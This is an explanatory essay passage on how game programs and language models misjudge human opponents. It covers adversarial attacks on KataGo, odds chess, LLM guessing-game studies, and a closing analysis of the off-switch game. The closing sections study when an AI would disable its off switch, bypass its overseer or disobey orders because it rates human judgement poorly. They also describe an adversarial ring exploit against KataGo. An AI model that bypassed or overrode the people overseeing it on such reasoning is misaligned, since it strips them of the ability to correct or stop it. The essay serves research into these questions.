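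Practice with rings did not fix other kinds of weakness. One adversary that did not use a ring beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, at 512 simulations per move. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to recapture a stone, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented it.

The defences did make attacks harder. An adversary trained from an earlier starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. They also suggest training against a varied group of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

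### Did KataGo underestimate its opponents?

Wang and colleagues explain that a program trained by self-play uses its own network to predict the other side's moves. KataGo therefore plans as if its opponent played like KataGo, which greatly overestimates the general skill of a poor player like the adversary. KataGo's confidence just before a loss looks like contempt for its opponent, but it does not come from a low estimate of the opponent's skill.

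The evidence suggests that KataGo misreads the board. David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment on the explainer. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer. It could count a group's liberties by adding up the counts from neighbouring stones at each stone and passing on the total. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. In a ring, the counts can travel all the way around, so the network may count the same liberties two or three times. It might then treat a ring with six liberties as being as safe as a group with 12 or 18.

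Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. His best evidence was that KataGo's error disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the group inside was still surrounded. He estimated that large, dangerous rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training would have done little to teach KataGo a better method.

Tseng and colleagues tested a transformer partly to check this idea, since a transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. It still lost to the ring attack, so the original type of network can't be the whole cause. They consider self-play a likely cause.

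Wu also found that other Go programs badly misjudged rings in test positions he set up by hand, so the error can occur without an opponent. If KataGo were playing the other side, its network would presumably still rate the ring as safe. KataGo would then have little reason to try to capture the ring, and would be underestimating itself as much as its opponent.

KataGo does underestimate people in a narrow sense, because it learned in training to treat a certain kind of group as impossible to capture, and some people can capture it. This fits the earlier definition of underestimation, but the term suggests the wrong remedy. Rating its opponents more highly would not help, because KataGo already models them as its equals. It needs to evaluate rings correctly, or to predict its opponent's plan well enough to detect the capture in advance. More simulations help a little with both, which may be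 why the adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72% when KataGo ran 10 million of them.

The adversary, by contrast, had an excellent model of its opponent because it could query KataGo's own network. Against two other strong programs, it still predicted KataGo's moves, and it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Part of the drop must come from the fact that it never trained against those programs, so the figures don't isolate the value of the predictions. Even so, a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games at that level.

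### Chess without a queen

A program can also do worse than it should by overestimating its opponent. Chess players have long evened out mismatches by giving odds, meaning that the stronger player starts without a piece. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal reports trying this against the program Stockfish. Titotal estimates their own chess rating at about 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master and about 3550 for Stockfish. Under the rating formula, titotal would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning an even game.

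When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game out of ten. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, each side won two games out of four. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win, because the extra rook sits in a corner and does little until late in the game.

titotal's method was to avoid obvious blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a player with a full set of pieces has 39 points and a player without a queen has 30, so the full side has 30% more. If the players trade off all their knights and bishops, the count becomes 27 to 18, and the full side has 50% more. There are also fewer pieces left with which Stockfish can set traps.

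Stockfish made winning easier for its weaker opponent than it had to. Like Rybka, it plans for the reply that it would choose itself. When it is a queen down, nearly every move loses against that reply, so its search gives little basis for choosing the move that a weak player is most likely to answer badly. titotal suspected that a human grandmaster might do better from a queen down by setting traps to suit the opponent.

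titotal concludes that a large enough advantage in resources can beat a large advantage in intelligence. A later section considers whether chess tells us much about real conflicts, but even within chess the result depends on the program. LeelaQueenOdds is a version of the chess program Leela that also plays without its queen, and it beats far stronger players than titotal. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put its playing strength at between 2000 and 2700, depending on how much time the players had. By the end of 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person needed nearly the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even with it in fast games.

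The main difference is the opponent it trained against. One of its trainers, Mcgowan, explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the handicapped network plays hundreds of thousands of games against a network that imitates people, and the two never switch sides. The program therefore learns how to play with a missing piece and how a human is likely to reply.

The same approach worked with smaller handicaps. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which Leela played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, starting each game without one of its knights. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. An older program, Komodo Dragon, had won three, drawn eight and lost ten in its three matches against grandmasters at the same odds.

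### Changing only the belief about the opponent

LeelaQueenOdds and Stockfish differ in many ways, and titotal's games are too few for a precise comparison. Joshi ran a better-controlled test by changing how Leela's search treats the opponent.

In an ordinary search, the program works out which replies are best for the opponent and simulates them more often, so its imagined opponent gets stronger as the search continues. In Joshi's version, after a set number of simulations from a position where the opponent is to move, the program freezes the mix of replies, including the bad ones. It keeps improving its own moves, so it plans carefully against an opponent who still makes mistakes.

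Joshi had both versions play without a queen against the same opponent.

| Simulations per move | Win rate with ordinary search | Win rate when the opponent's replies are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the program played worse after a certain point, even though it was searching 25 times as much. It found how a perfect opponent would refute its traps, so it stopped setting them. With the frozen replies, more search always helped. After the team added frozen replies to the Leela bots that play people online, the bots' ratings rose by about 150 points.

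This is the strongest evidence here that a program wins more games when it correctly judges its opponent to be weak. At 20,000 simulations, the program missed more than half of its possible wins because it overrated its opponent.

Joshi also tested what happens when the program underestimates its opponent. He had it play ordinary chess against itself and froze the replies earlier and earlier, so that each side planned for a weaker opponent than it faced. When both sides assumed a strong opponent, most games were draws. When the replies froze after about five simulations, only half were draws, and when they froze after one, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than two and a half to one. According to Joshi, the players had started choosing moves that work against weak opponents but are objectively bad. Both sides made the same mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how much one player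 would lose by making it alone.

### Where the estimate of people stops fitting

The Leela bots depend on general assumptions about how people play, and their record shows where those assumptions work. One bot, LeelaPieceOdds, offers handicaps ranging from a single knight to a queen and two rooks. The Leela team estimated that each point of missing material lowers its strength by about 70 rating points. By the team's piece values, giving up a queen and two rooks instead of one knight would lower its rating by about 1,060 points.

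*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* plots the bot's results by handicap, by the player's rating and by the time allowed. Its author suspects that the figures make the bot look too good. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a harder setting, while people who keep losing stay interested. People also tend to copy the bot's quick pace. One reader added that people may resign early because the games don't affect their ratings. The data also show some odd effects from small numbers, including a spike caused by one person who played more than a thousand games.

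Organised events give more reliable results because the players had prizes to play for. In November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem played slow games against the Leela bots, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. In the 31 games that Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew eight and lost five, which corresponds to a rating of 2321.

Leela does much better when people have less time. In games with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move, Leela again played without a rook and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. That corresponds to a rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in the slow games. The usual gap in quality between fast and slow chess is about 500 points, so time to think seems to help people more when the program starts with a handicap.

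Leela's training may explain some of this. A commenter on the LeelaPieceOdds data said that, as far as they knew, the human-imitating networks used in training don't account for the clock. If so, Leela predicts the same play from someone with 90 minutes as from someone with three. It would be more likely to underestimate the player with more time, and its traps would fail more often against them. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela when it played without a rook scored at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy, while some players who scored above 90% still lost.

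Some exceptional players also don't fit the general pattern. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. Titled players played more than 400 games, with three minutes each and one extra second per move. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day. He said it had helped to have played many one-minute games against the version without a queen. Xiong could learn Leela's habits, but Leela was trained on people in general and did not study him. The LeelaPieceOdds data release suggests that a future version could adapt to a particular player by analysing their past games.

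Leela's low estimate of people would also be less reliable against other programs. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots, says they do far better than normal programs against opponents trained on human games, but that their advantage over traditional chess programs is probably smaller (*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

### What it costs to expect too much

Even the Leela bots sometimes overrate people. They play as if their opponent were good enough to score 50% despite the handicap. When the opening goes well for the human, Leela will often accept an early draw by repeating moves. This is sensible against a master, but a weaker player would probably have made a mistake later. In Jerusalem, weaker players tended to take these draws while stronger ones played on. Leela's performance rating was 2417 against players rated above about 2150, compared with 2321 overall. The sample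 is small, and many of the players were young and may have been better than their ratings, but the team says the pattern is normal for these bots.

KataGo has had a similar problem in handicap games of Go, where the weaker player begins with extra stones. In *KataGo new run*, the program's author, lightvector, explains that it normally looks for positions that would be good if two equal players finished the game. To improve its handicap play, he added practice games in which one side ran many more simulations than the other, and told the network which side it was on. The stronger side learned to make the game messy, and the weaker side learned to keep it simple. This training teaches KataGo what mistakes it makes when it runs fewer simulations, but people may make different ones. Even the weaker side in these practice games plays at the level of a very strong amateur.

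In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo in a three-game match with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. KataGo won the first game. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that its second move was one people rarely play. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless.

In the second game, KataGo began with a long, intricate standard sequence in which one mistake can ruin a player's position. Shin, who is known for playing like a computer, followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* (2026). By then a quarter of the board was settled, which left KataGo less room to complicate the game, and Shin won by 4.5 points.

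Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), his chance of winning never fell below 95%. Shin said afterwards that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it takes no desperate risks even when behind. A program that overrates its opponent would be expected to play this way. If it assumes Shin will answer a gamble correctly, it will evaluate the gamble as only making its position worse.

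Three games are too few to show that bolder play would have worked, and Shin wasn't confident that he could keep beating KataGo with two stones. A gamble would also need to be one Shin was likely to answer wrongly, and a program trained by self-play has little information about which those are. Shin knew by heart one sequence that might trip up most professionals.

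## Do language models underrate people?

A Go program's opponent model comes from its practice games, whereas a language model's training text includes a great deal about people. Researchers can also ask a language model to play against people, and several have done so with the guessing game described earlier, in which the winner comes closest to two-thirds of the average.

In October 2025, Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the game. The prompt described the opponents as humans, as "other AI models" or as "AI models like you". Each model answered 50 times under each description, for a total of 4,200 answers.

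Twenty-one models guessed much lower against AIs than against humans, typically 0 rather than 20. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually guessed 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves. The other nine mostly guessed lower against other AIs than against humans, and lower still against AIs like themselves. Claude Opus 4, for example, typically guessed 19 against humans, 8 against other AIs and 3 against AIs like itself. Most of the remaining seven models were older or smaller, and several typically guessed the same number against every opponent. That number was 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0 for GPT-4.1 nano.

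Kim treats a lower guess as a sign that a model has a higher opinion of its opponents, and concludes that the 21 models rank themselves above other AIs and other AIs above humans. The evidence that they rank other AIs above humans is much stronger than the evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs. All 21 models guessed far lower against AIs than against humans. Guesses against "AI models like you" were lower still, but only by about one point on average, and only eight models showed this further drop in their typical guesses.

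### What a guess of 20 implies

This ranking doesn't show whether the models underrate people. To find out, we can use each guess to calculate the average the player expected. A player who wants to win guesses two-thirds of the average she expects, so that average is one and a half times her guess. A guess of 20 implies an expected average of 30.

Real groups typically average between 20 and 35, so 30 is a good estimate for people in general. It slightly overrates the chief executives mentioned earlier, who averaged 38, and underrates the Caltech students, who averaged 23. The models placed people below AIs but predicted people's play fairly accurately.

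The models were less accurate about one another. A guess of 0 implies an expected average of 0, but the 28 models' guesses against other AIs averaged about 8.6. If they had all played together, the winning number would have been about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which typically guessed 5, would have beaten the twelve models that usually guessed 0.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Kim. Five models from 2024 played 16 versions of the game, each copied from an experiment with real people. Four of the five generally guessed lower than people had, and the researchers concluded that models tend to overestimate their opponents' sophistication. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that the models often lose because they play "too smart".

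However, guessing lower than people do is not enough to show this, because the winning number is always a third below the average. Even a player who judged the group perfectly would guess lower than the group did. Comparing the expected averages is fairer. The table gives them for the three large-group versions that have a two-thirds target and a human average reported in the study. A higher expected average means a lower opinion of the opponents.

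| Opponents | Real average | GPT-4o expected | GPT-4o mini expected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet expected | Gemini 1.5 Flash expected | Llama 3.1 8B expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates in various subjects | 37 | 32 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 54 |
| First-year economics students | 29 | 36 | 34 | 34 | 20 | 63 |
| Audiences at game theory conferences | 19 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 57 |

Leaving Llama aside, all four models overrated the mixed undergraduates and the conference audiences. Three of them slightly underrated the economics students, and all four expected less of these students than of the mixed undergraduates, although the real economics students guessed lower. The label "economics students" may have misled the models. In a two-player version of the experiment, the prompt said that the students had no formal training in game theory.

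The two studies are therefore compatible. Kim measured a relative rating by comparing the models' guesses when playing humans with their guesses when playing AIs. Alekseenko and colleagues compared the models' guesses with people's guesses. Once the guesses are converted into expected averages, both studies suggest that most of the models make fairly small errors about ordinary people, and the second also suggests a tendency to overrate experts.

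### Does a guess express a belief?

We can infer what a model expected of the other players from its guess only if it predicted what they would do and chose the best response. Llama probably did neither, since its guess of 42 against economics students is the best response only if they average 63, which is higher than the average from random guessing.

The better models didn't always choose a best response either. With only two players, the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 40, for example, the average is 30 and the target is 20. A guess of 0 therefore cannot lose. Yet against a single economics student, the four better models in Alekseenko and colleagues' study guessed between 21 and 26 on average. The models evidently misunderstood the game, so we can learn very little from these guesses about their opinion of the student.

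Another problem is that the prompt in that study told each model it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so some models may have imitated the opponents instead of trying to beat them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed 42 on average against people with low scores on a test of reflective thinking, and in one explanation it described itself as a low scorer who goes with their first instinct.

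If Claude was also imitating the economics students, its average guess of 23 was its prediction of what they would guess. They actually guessed 29, so Claude would have overrated them, which reverses the conclusion about them. Kim's prompt did not ask the models to share their opponents' abilities, so the guesses it produced are easier to interpret.

Even so, Kim's design cannot show why so many models guessed 0 against AIs. They may have expected AIs to reason all the way to the Nash equilibrium. They may also have chosen 0 because it is the textbook answer to this game and they expected other models to give it too. Against "AI models like you", a model may have expected its opponents to give whatever answer it gave. Every number would then lead to a tie, and the model may have chosen 0 only because it is the best-known answer.

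Kim's results section describes the opponents as "advanced AI models", but the prompts printed in the paper do not include the word "advanced", so it is unclear whether the models saw it. If they did, it may have encouraged lower guesses.

People behave in a similar way, and their explanations show why a 0 is hard to interpret. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play for a £3 prize in groups of three. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4% to 15%. (They played the human version first, so practice may explain part of the change.)

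Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the chatbots, six said the chatbots could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. Kim's method would attribute the same opinion of their opponents to all ten.

The students also greatly overrated the chatbots, both of which guessed 50. This did not hurt their results, since any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50.

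### Remembered answers and learning from play

Models may do well against people in this game because their training data described how people play it. In one explanation that Alekseenko and colleagues quote, Claude cited studies of how many steps of reasoning players usually take. A model could judge people accurately in a famous experiment and still misjudge them at a task nobody has written about.

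Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that a model's depth of reasoning depends on the type of game and then stays fixed. Part of the evidence is a game in which four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so a contribution helps the group but costs the contributor. People usually start by giving about half their tokens and give less as the rounds go on. The models kept giving the same amount or gave more, and they did not cut back in a round announced as the last. Teo tested only Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters.

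Stronger models seem to learn about an opponent from its moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was more accurate than people at judging how deeply its opponents reasoned. GPT-5 scored better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people and a DeepSeek model scored worse. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that leading models won more often than people at repeated rock-paper-scissors.

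In both studies the opponents were simple programs. All 15 rock-paper-scissors programs had patterns that a player could learn and exploit. People can change their approach once they notice they are losing, so these results don't show that a model would keep up with a person trying to mislead it.

### Newer models and unusual people

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against records of real people playing the guessing game. None of the 20 models won more than 17% of its sessions. Newer models were evidently no better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%, while the much older GPT-4.1 won 17%. A win rate doesn't show whether a model guessed too high or too low. It also has to be judged against the size of the groups, since an average player in a group of six wins about 17% of the time.

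The same researchers found that models underestimate how much people differ. They compared the spread of the models' predictions with the spread of real answers on nine tasks, including economic games and personality surveys. The highest-ranking general-purpose models predicted the average fairly accurately, but their predictions had only 53% to 70% of the real spread.

A model that underestimates how much people vary could be right about the average person and still badly underrate the best people. Suppose scores on some task follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. About one person in 44 will score 70 or more. A model that assumed 53% of the true spread (the figure for Claude Opus 5) would predict such a score for only about one person in 12,000.

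This example goes beyond what Huang and colleagues measured, because their tasks mostly tested choices and personality, not skill. If the pattern extends to skill, it would matter most when a system faces many people at once and fails if any one of them beats it. AlphaGo had a similar problem when it faced Lee Sedol after preparing for the moves people usually play.

### Do models expect people to be too rational?

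The best evidence that models overrate people comes from choices between gambles. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two options with stated prizes and probabilities. A typical problem might offer a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone maximizing expected value would take it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

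When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, it nearly always predicted the option with the higher expected value. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximize expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. Of the five models tested, the weakest, Llama 3 8B, came closest to the human figure, at 0.57.

Reasoning still helped GPT-4o predict people's choices, raising the correlation between its predictions and the real choices from 0.48 to 0.61. But the researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. It expected the monkeys to be less rational than people, and those predictions were closer to what people had chosen than its predictions about people were.

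Liu and colleagues suggest that training text may be part of the cause, because writers and editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication. Models may also have picked up the human habit of assuming that other people choose rationally. In a second experiment, models and people judged how strongly someone liked an item from that person's choices. Both largely made this assumption, and GPT-4o's judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with people's.

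These results concern only one kind of ability. A person may turn down a good gamble because she dislikes risk. A model that expected her to accept it would then have misjudged her preferences, but not necessarily her skill. The models in the study also date from 2024.

The exam study by Li, Chen and colleagues, discussed earlier, is closer to a test of skill, and the more advanced models overrated people there too.

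### A contest that people won

People can still beat language models at some strategy games. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources. In their version, two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match.

In the largest tournament, 207 strategies written by people and 207 written by 26 language models all played one another. The human strategies took the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models' strategies.

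The strongest models did much better than these averages suggest. The average human strategy earned about 238 points from 413 matches, calculated from the published scores with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strategies averaged 294, and those of Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 also beat the human average, but the best human strategy earned more, with 357. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 178, and the weakest model, a small version of Llama, averaged 67.

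The models' most common weakness was dividing the trips too evenly. An even split puts 11 trips into eight states and 12 into the ninth. An opponent who expects this can put 12 trips into eight states and the last four into a state where the even splitter has 11. The opponent then wins seven states, ties one and loses one. In about 27% of the models' strategies, only one state got more than 11 trips, as in an even split, compared with 7% of the human strategies.

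The best human strategy went several steps further. It put 14 to 22 trips into each of five states and one to four into each of the others. Winning five states is enough to win the match, and a few trips can win a state the opponent has abandoned.

A player who divides the trips evenly acts as if nobody else will reason even one step about it. Models that did this may have underrated their opponents, which, according to the prompt, would include several hundred human strategies. They may equally have not thought about opponents at all. Dagaev and colleagues analysed the strategies but did not measure what the models expected, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

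Most of the human players barely changed their strategies between a tournament against only people and the tournaments that included models, so they didn't win by studying the models. The researchers attribute the players' success to better rules of thumb, and note that different prompts or feedback between rounds might change how the models play.

### Do models discount human advice?

Kim suggests that models that expect people to reason poorly may discount what people tell them, explain too much or dominate joint decisions. The experiment did not test this, because no person gave the models advice. The models' guesses in the number game do not imply it either, because a model can expect AIs to play better than people and still trust a patient's account of her own symptoms.

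A direct test would give models the same advice, labelled in some trials as coming from a human and in others as coming from an AI. It would also state how often the adviser had been right, because ignoring a poor adviser is reasonable.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a human reviewer answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the reviewer is right 31% of the time. If the model estimates the reviewer's accuracy at only 60%, it will put that chance at 14%. The model would favour its own answer either way, but a 31% chance is a much better reason to check its work first. An experiment could detect this error by comparing the weight models give to advice with the weight the adviser's record justifies.

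### Which way the models err

The direction of the error depends on whom a model is judging and on the task.

| Setting | Direction of the error |
|---|---|
| Guessing game against "humans" | Close to accurate for typical groups |
| Guessing game against students | Most models overrated mixed undergraduates; three of five slightly underrated economics students, unless they were imitating them |
| Guessing game against game theorists | Four of five models overrated them |
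| Guessing game against other AIs | The twelve models that usually guessed 0 overrated them |
| Choices between gambles | Models overrated how closely people follow expected value |
| Exam questions | The more advanced models overrated students |
| Variety among people in games and surveys | Models expected too little of it, which would make them underrate the best people if the same is true of skill |
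| Colonel Blotto | Unknown; the even splits are consistent with underrating opponents or with ignoring them |

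## How can a low opinion of human judgement make a system resist correction?

A machine built only to help someone may still have a reason to overrule her. If it believes she often makes bad decisions, it may expect her to be better off when it ignores her. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this reasoning holds in a simple case. Later researchers have extended and criticised their model.

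### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. She knows what U is, and it may be negative. The robot doesn't know U and can only assign probabilities to the values it might take. It wants whatever is best for her, and it has three choices:

- It can act without asking, which gives her U. This covers any way of bypassing her, such as disabling its off switch.
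- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which gives her U, or presses the off switch, which gives her 0.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a robot assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, which averages 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, compared with 10 for booking without asking.

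Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the gain from asking as

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. The first term is the average result of asking. The second is the best average result the robot can get without asking, either by acting or by switching itself off. For Rob, Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

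Δ is never negative if the person is rational, meaning that she allows every action that is good for her and stops every action that is bad. Asking then gives her the better of U and 0 in every case, while a robot that decides alone has to make one choice for all the cases it can't tell apart. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is nearly sure which. For example, if Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, it is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, but asking is still worth more on average (40.5) than booking (40).

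The result holds only if her answer carries information about U. If lightning were as likely to trip the switch for a good action as for a bad one, a robot that waited for it would get U some of the time and 0 the rest. It would do at least as well by picking whichever it expected to be better. A robot that thinks a person's decisions are random has the same reason to bypass her.

### How poor would her judgement have to be?

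Real people fall somewhere between perfect judgement and lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent them with noisy rationality, a model in which a person makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she makes no mistakes, and at very large values her decision is close to a coin toss. If an action would leave her half a point worse off, she would wrongly allow it less than 1% of the time at β = 0.1 and 38% of the time at β = 1.

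If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from asking becomes

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

C is a correction, in which the person overrides what the robot would have done on its own. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction means pressing the off switch. The term |μ|Pr(C) is the average loss corrections would cause if they were independent of U.

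The other term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U. The variance σ² measures how much there is for the robot to learn. The slope π′ measures how quickly her chance of allowing an action rises as the action gets better, so E[π′] measures how closely her decisions track her interests. Asking is worthwhile only if this gain is larger than the loss.

Suppose the robot expects the action to be worth 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1. The action then has a 16% chance of being harmful. The table shows how the gain from asking depends on β.

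| β | Gain from what her answer reveals | Cost if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.159 | +0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.242 | 0.163 | +0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |

The robot should ask the person when β is below 0.5 and act without asking when β is above 0.5. If β is really 0.1 but the robot believes it is 1, the robot will bypass a person it should have consulted. Its only error is its low opinion of her judgement, since it has no conflicting goal and has reasoned correctly from what it believes.

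The next table shows the average result for her, depending on what the robot believes and what is true.

| What the robot believes | Result if β is really 0.1 | Result if β is really 1 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, so it asks | 1.079 | 0.875 |
| β = 1, so it acts | 1 | 1 |

In this example, overrating her loses 0.125 points, more than the 0.079 lost by underrating her. A system that overestimates how rational people are, as some language models do when predicting choices between gambles, would defer too often here.

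Underrating the human does little harm here because the robot is otherwise well informed. It knows the true odds that its action is harmful, so it loses only the benefit of a second opinion. The harm can be far greater if the robot is also wrong about the action, because it has then bypassed the person who could have stopped it.

### Confidence in oneself has the same effect

If the robot's belief follows a bell curve, it gains from asking the person only if β is below σ²/(2|μ|). This limit is 0.5 in the example, but it would fall to 0.08 if the belief's standard deviation, σ, were 0.4 instead of 1. The robot would then bypass the person even if it correctly estimated her β at 0.1.

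A robot can therefore bypass someone because it underrates her or because it is too sure of itself, and an observer who saw only the bypass could not tell which. A very confident robot will bypass her even if it underrates her only slightly. Neth points out that Rob may mishear Alice, taking a yes for a no or the reverse. When Rob is 90% sure that she will like the hotel, asking her is worthwhile only if the chance of a wrong answer is below about 1.2%. In the first version of the example, where Rob is 60% sure, the limit is about 31%. The arithmetic is the same whether Rob mishears or Alice misspeaks.

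In the extreme case, where the robot is certain what U is, it gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and loses by asking anyone else. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirmed this in a version of the game where the robot first learns a person's tastes from examples of her choices. In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot saw 30 slightly unreliable choices. A robot that settled on a single best estimate of her tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to her. Such a robot will ignore people even without underestimating them, as long as it knows that they sometimes make mistakes.

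Making robots as uncertain as possible has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants asks more often but produces less value for its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### When a low opinion is correct

Some people should not be given an off switch for an AI system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car may have a fault, but the toddler is unlikely to understand it or respond sensibly, so providing an off switch would be irresponsible. This argument depends on the toddler's reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. A car that treated that adult like the toddler would be underestimating the adult's judgement because of an unrelated limitation.

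A person's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether to consult her. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that bell curves and noisy rationality are often unnatural assumptions. They showed that the robot's best choice depends on five quantities, whatever the shape of its beliefs. These are the chance that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Asking is better than acting when the harm she would prevent exceeds the benefit she would block by mistake.

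For example, suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 50. The person stops half of the bad actions and wrongly stops a fifth of the good ones. She decides correctly 77% of the time, while a robot that always acts is right 90% of the time. But she prevents an average loss of 2.5 points (0.1 × 0.5 × 50) and blocks an average gain of only 1.8 (0.9 × 0.2 × 10), so asking her raises the average result from 4 points to 4.7.

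A robot that compared the two accuracy rates would correctly rank itself above her and wrongly conclude that it should ignore her. It would also go wrong if it used the right formula but thought she stopped only 30% of bad actions, because asking her is worthwhile only if she stops at least 36%. Her ability to notice a rare disaster matters most here, and a robot could easily underestimate it after watching her make many small mistakes in ordinary cases.

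### Obeying orders and learning from them

In the off-switch game, the robot makes one proposal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and decides whether to follow each one. The robot also uses the orders to learn what the person wants.

A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's own decisions. Milli and colleagues proved that if she is not perfectly rational, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying. It infers her preferences from her past orders and acts on them. As it learns, it follows fewer of her mistaken orders, and eventually it obeys only when she has given the best order. The worse her decisions are, the more the robot can eventually improve on them, but the longer it takes to learn, because poor decisions reveal less about what she wants.

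This argument for disobedience assumes that the robot is right about her. An example shows what happens if it isn't. Suppose a robot starts out 80% sure that its owner prefers tea to coffee, and getting the drink she prefers is worth one extra point to her. She orders coffee. If the robot believes her β is 0.5, it expects her to order her preferred drink 88% of the time. Her order then makes it 65% sure that she prefers coffee, so it brings coffee.

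If the robot believes that her β is 5, it expects her to order the right drink only 55% of the time. When she orders coffee, it is still 77% sure that she prefers tea, so it brings tea. She would have to order coffee seven times in a row before it brought her any, because it gives each order so little weight against its starting assumption.

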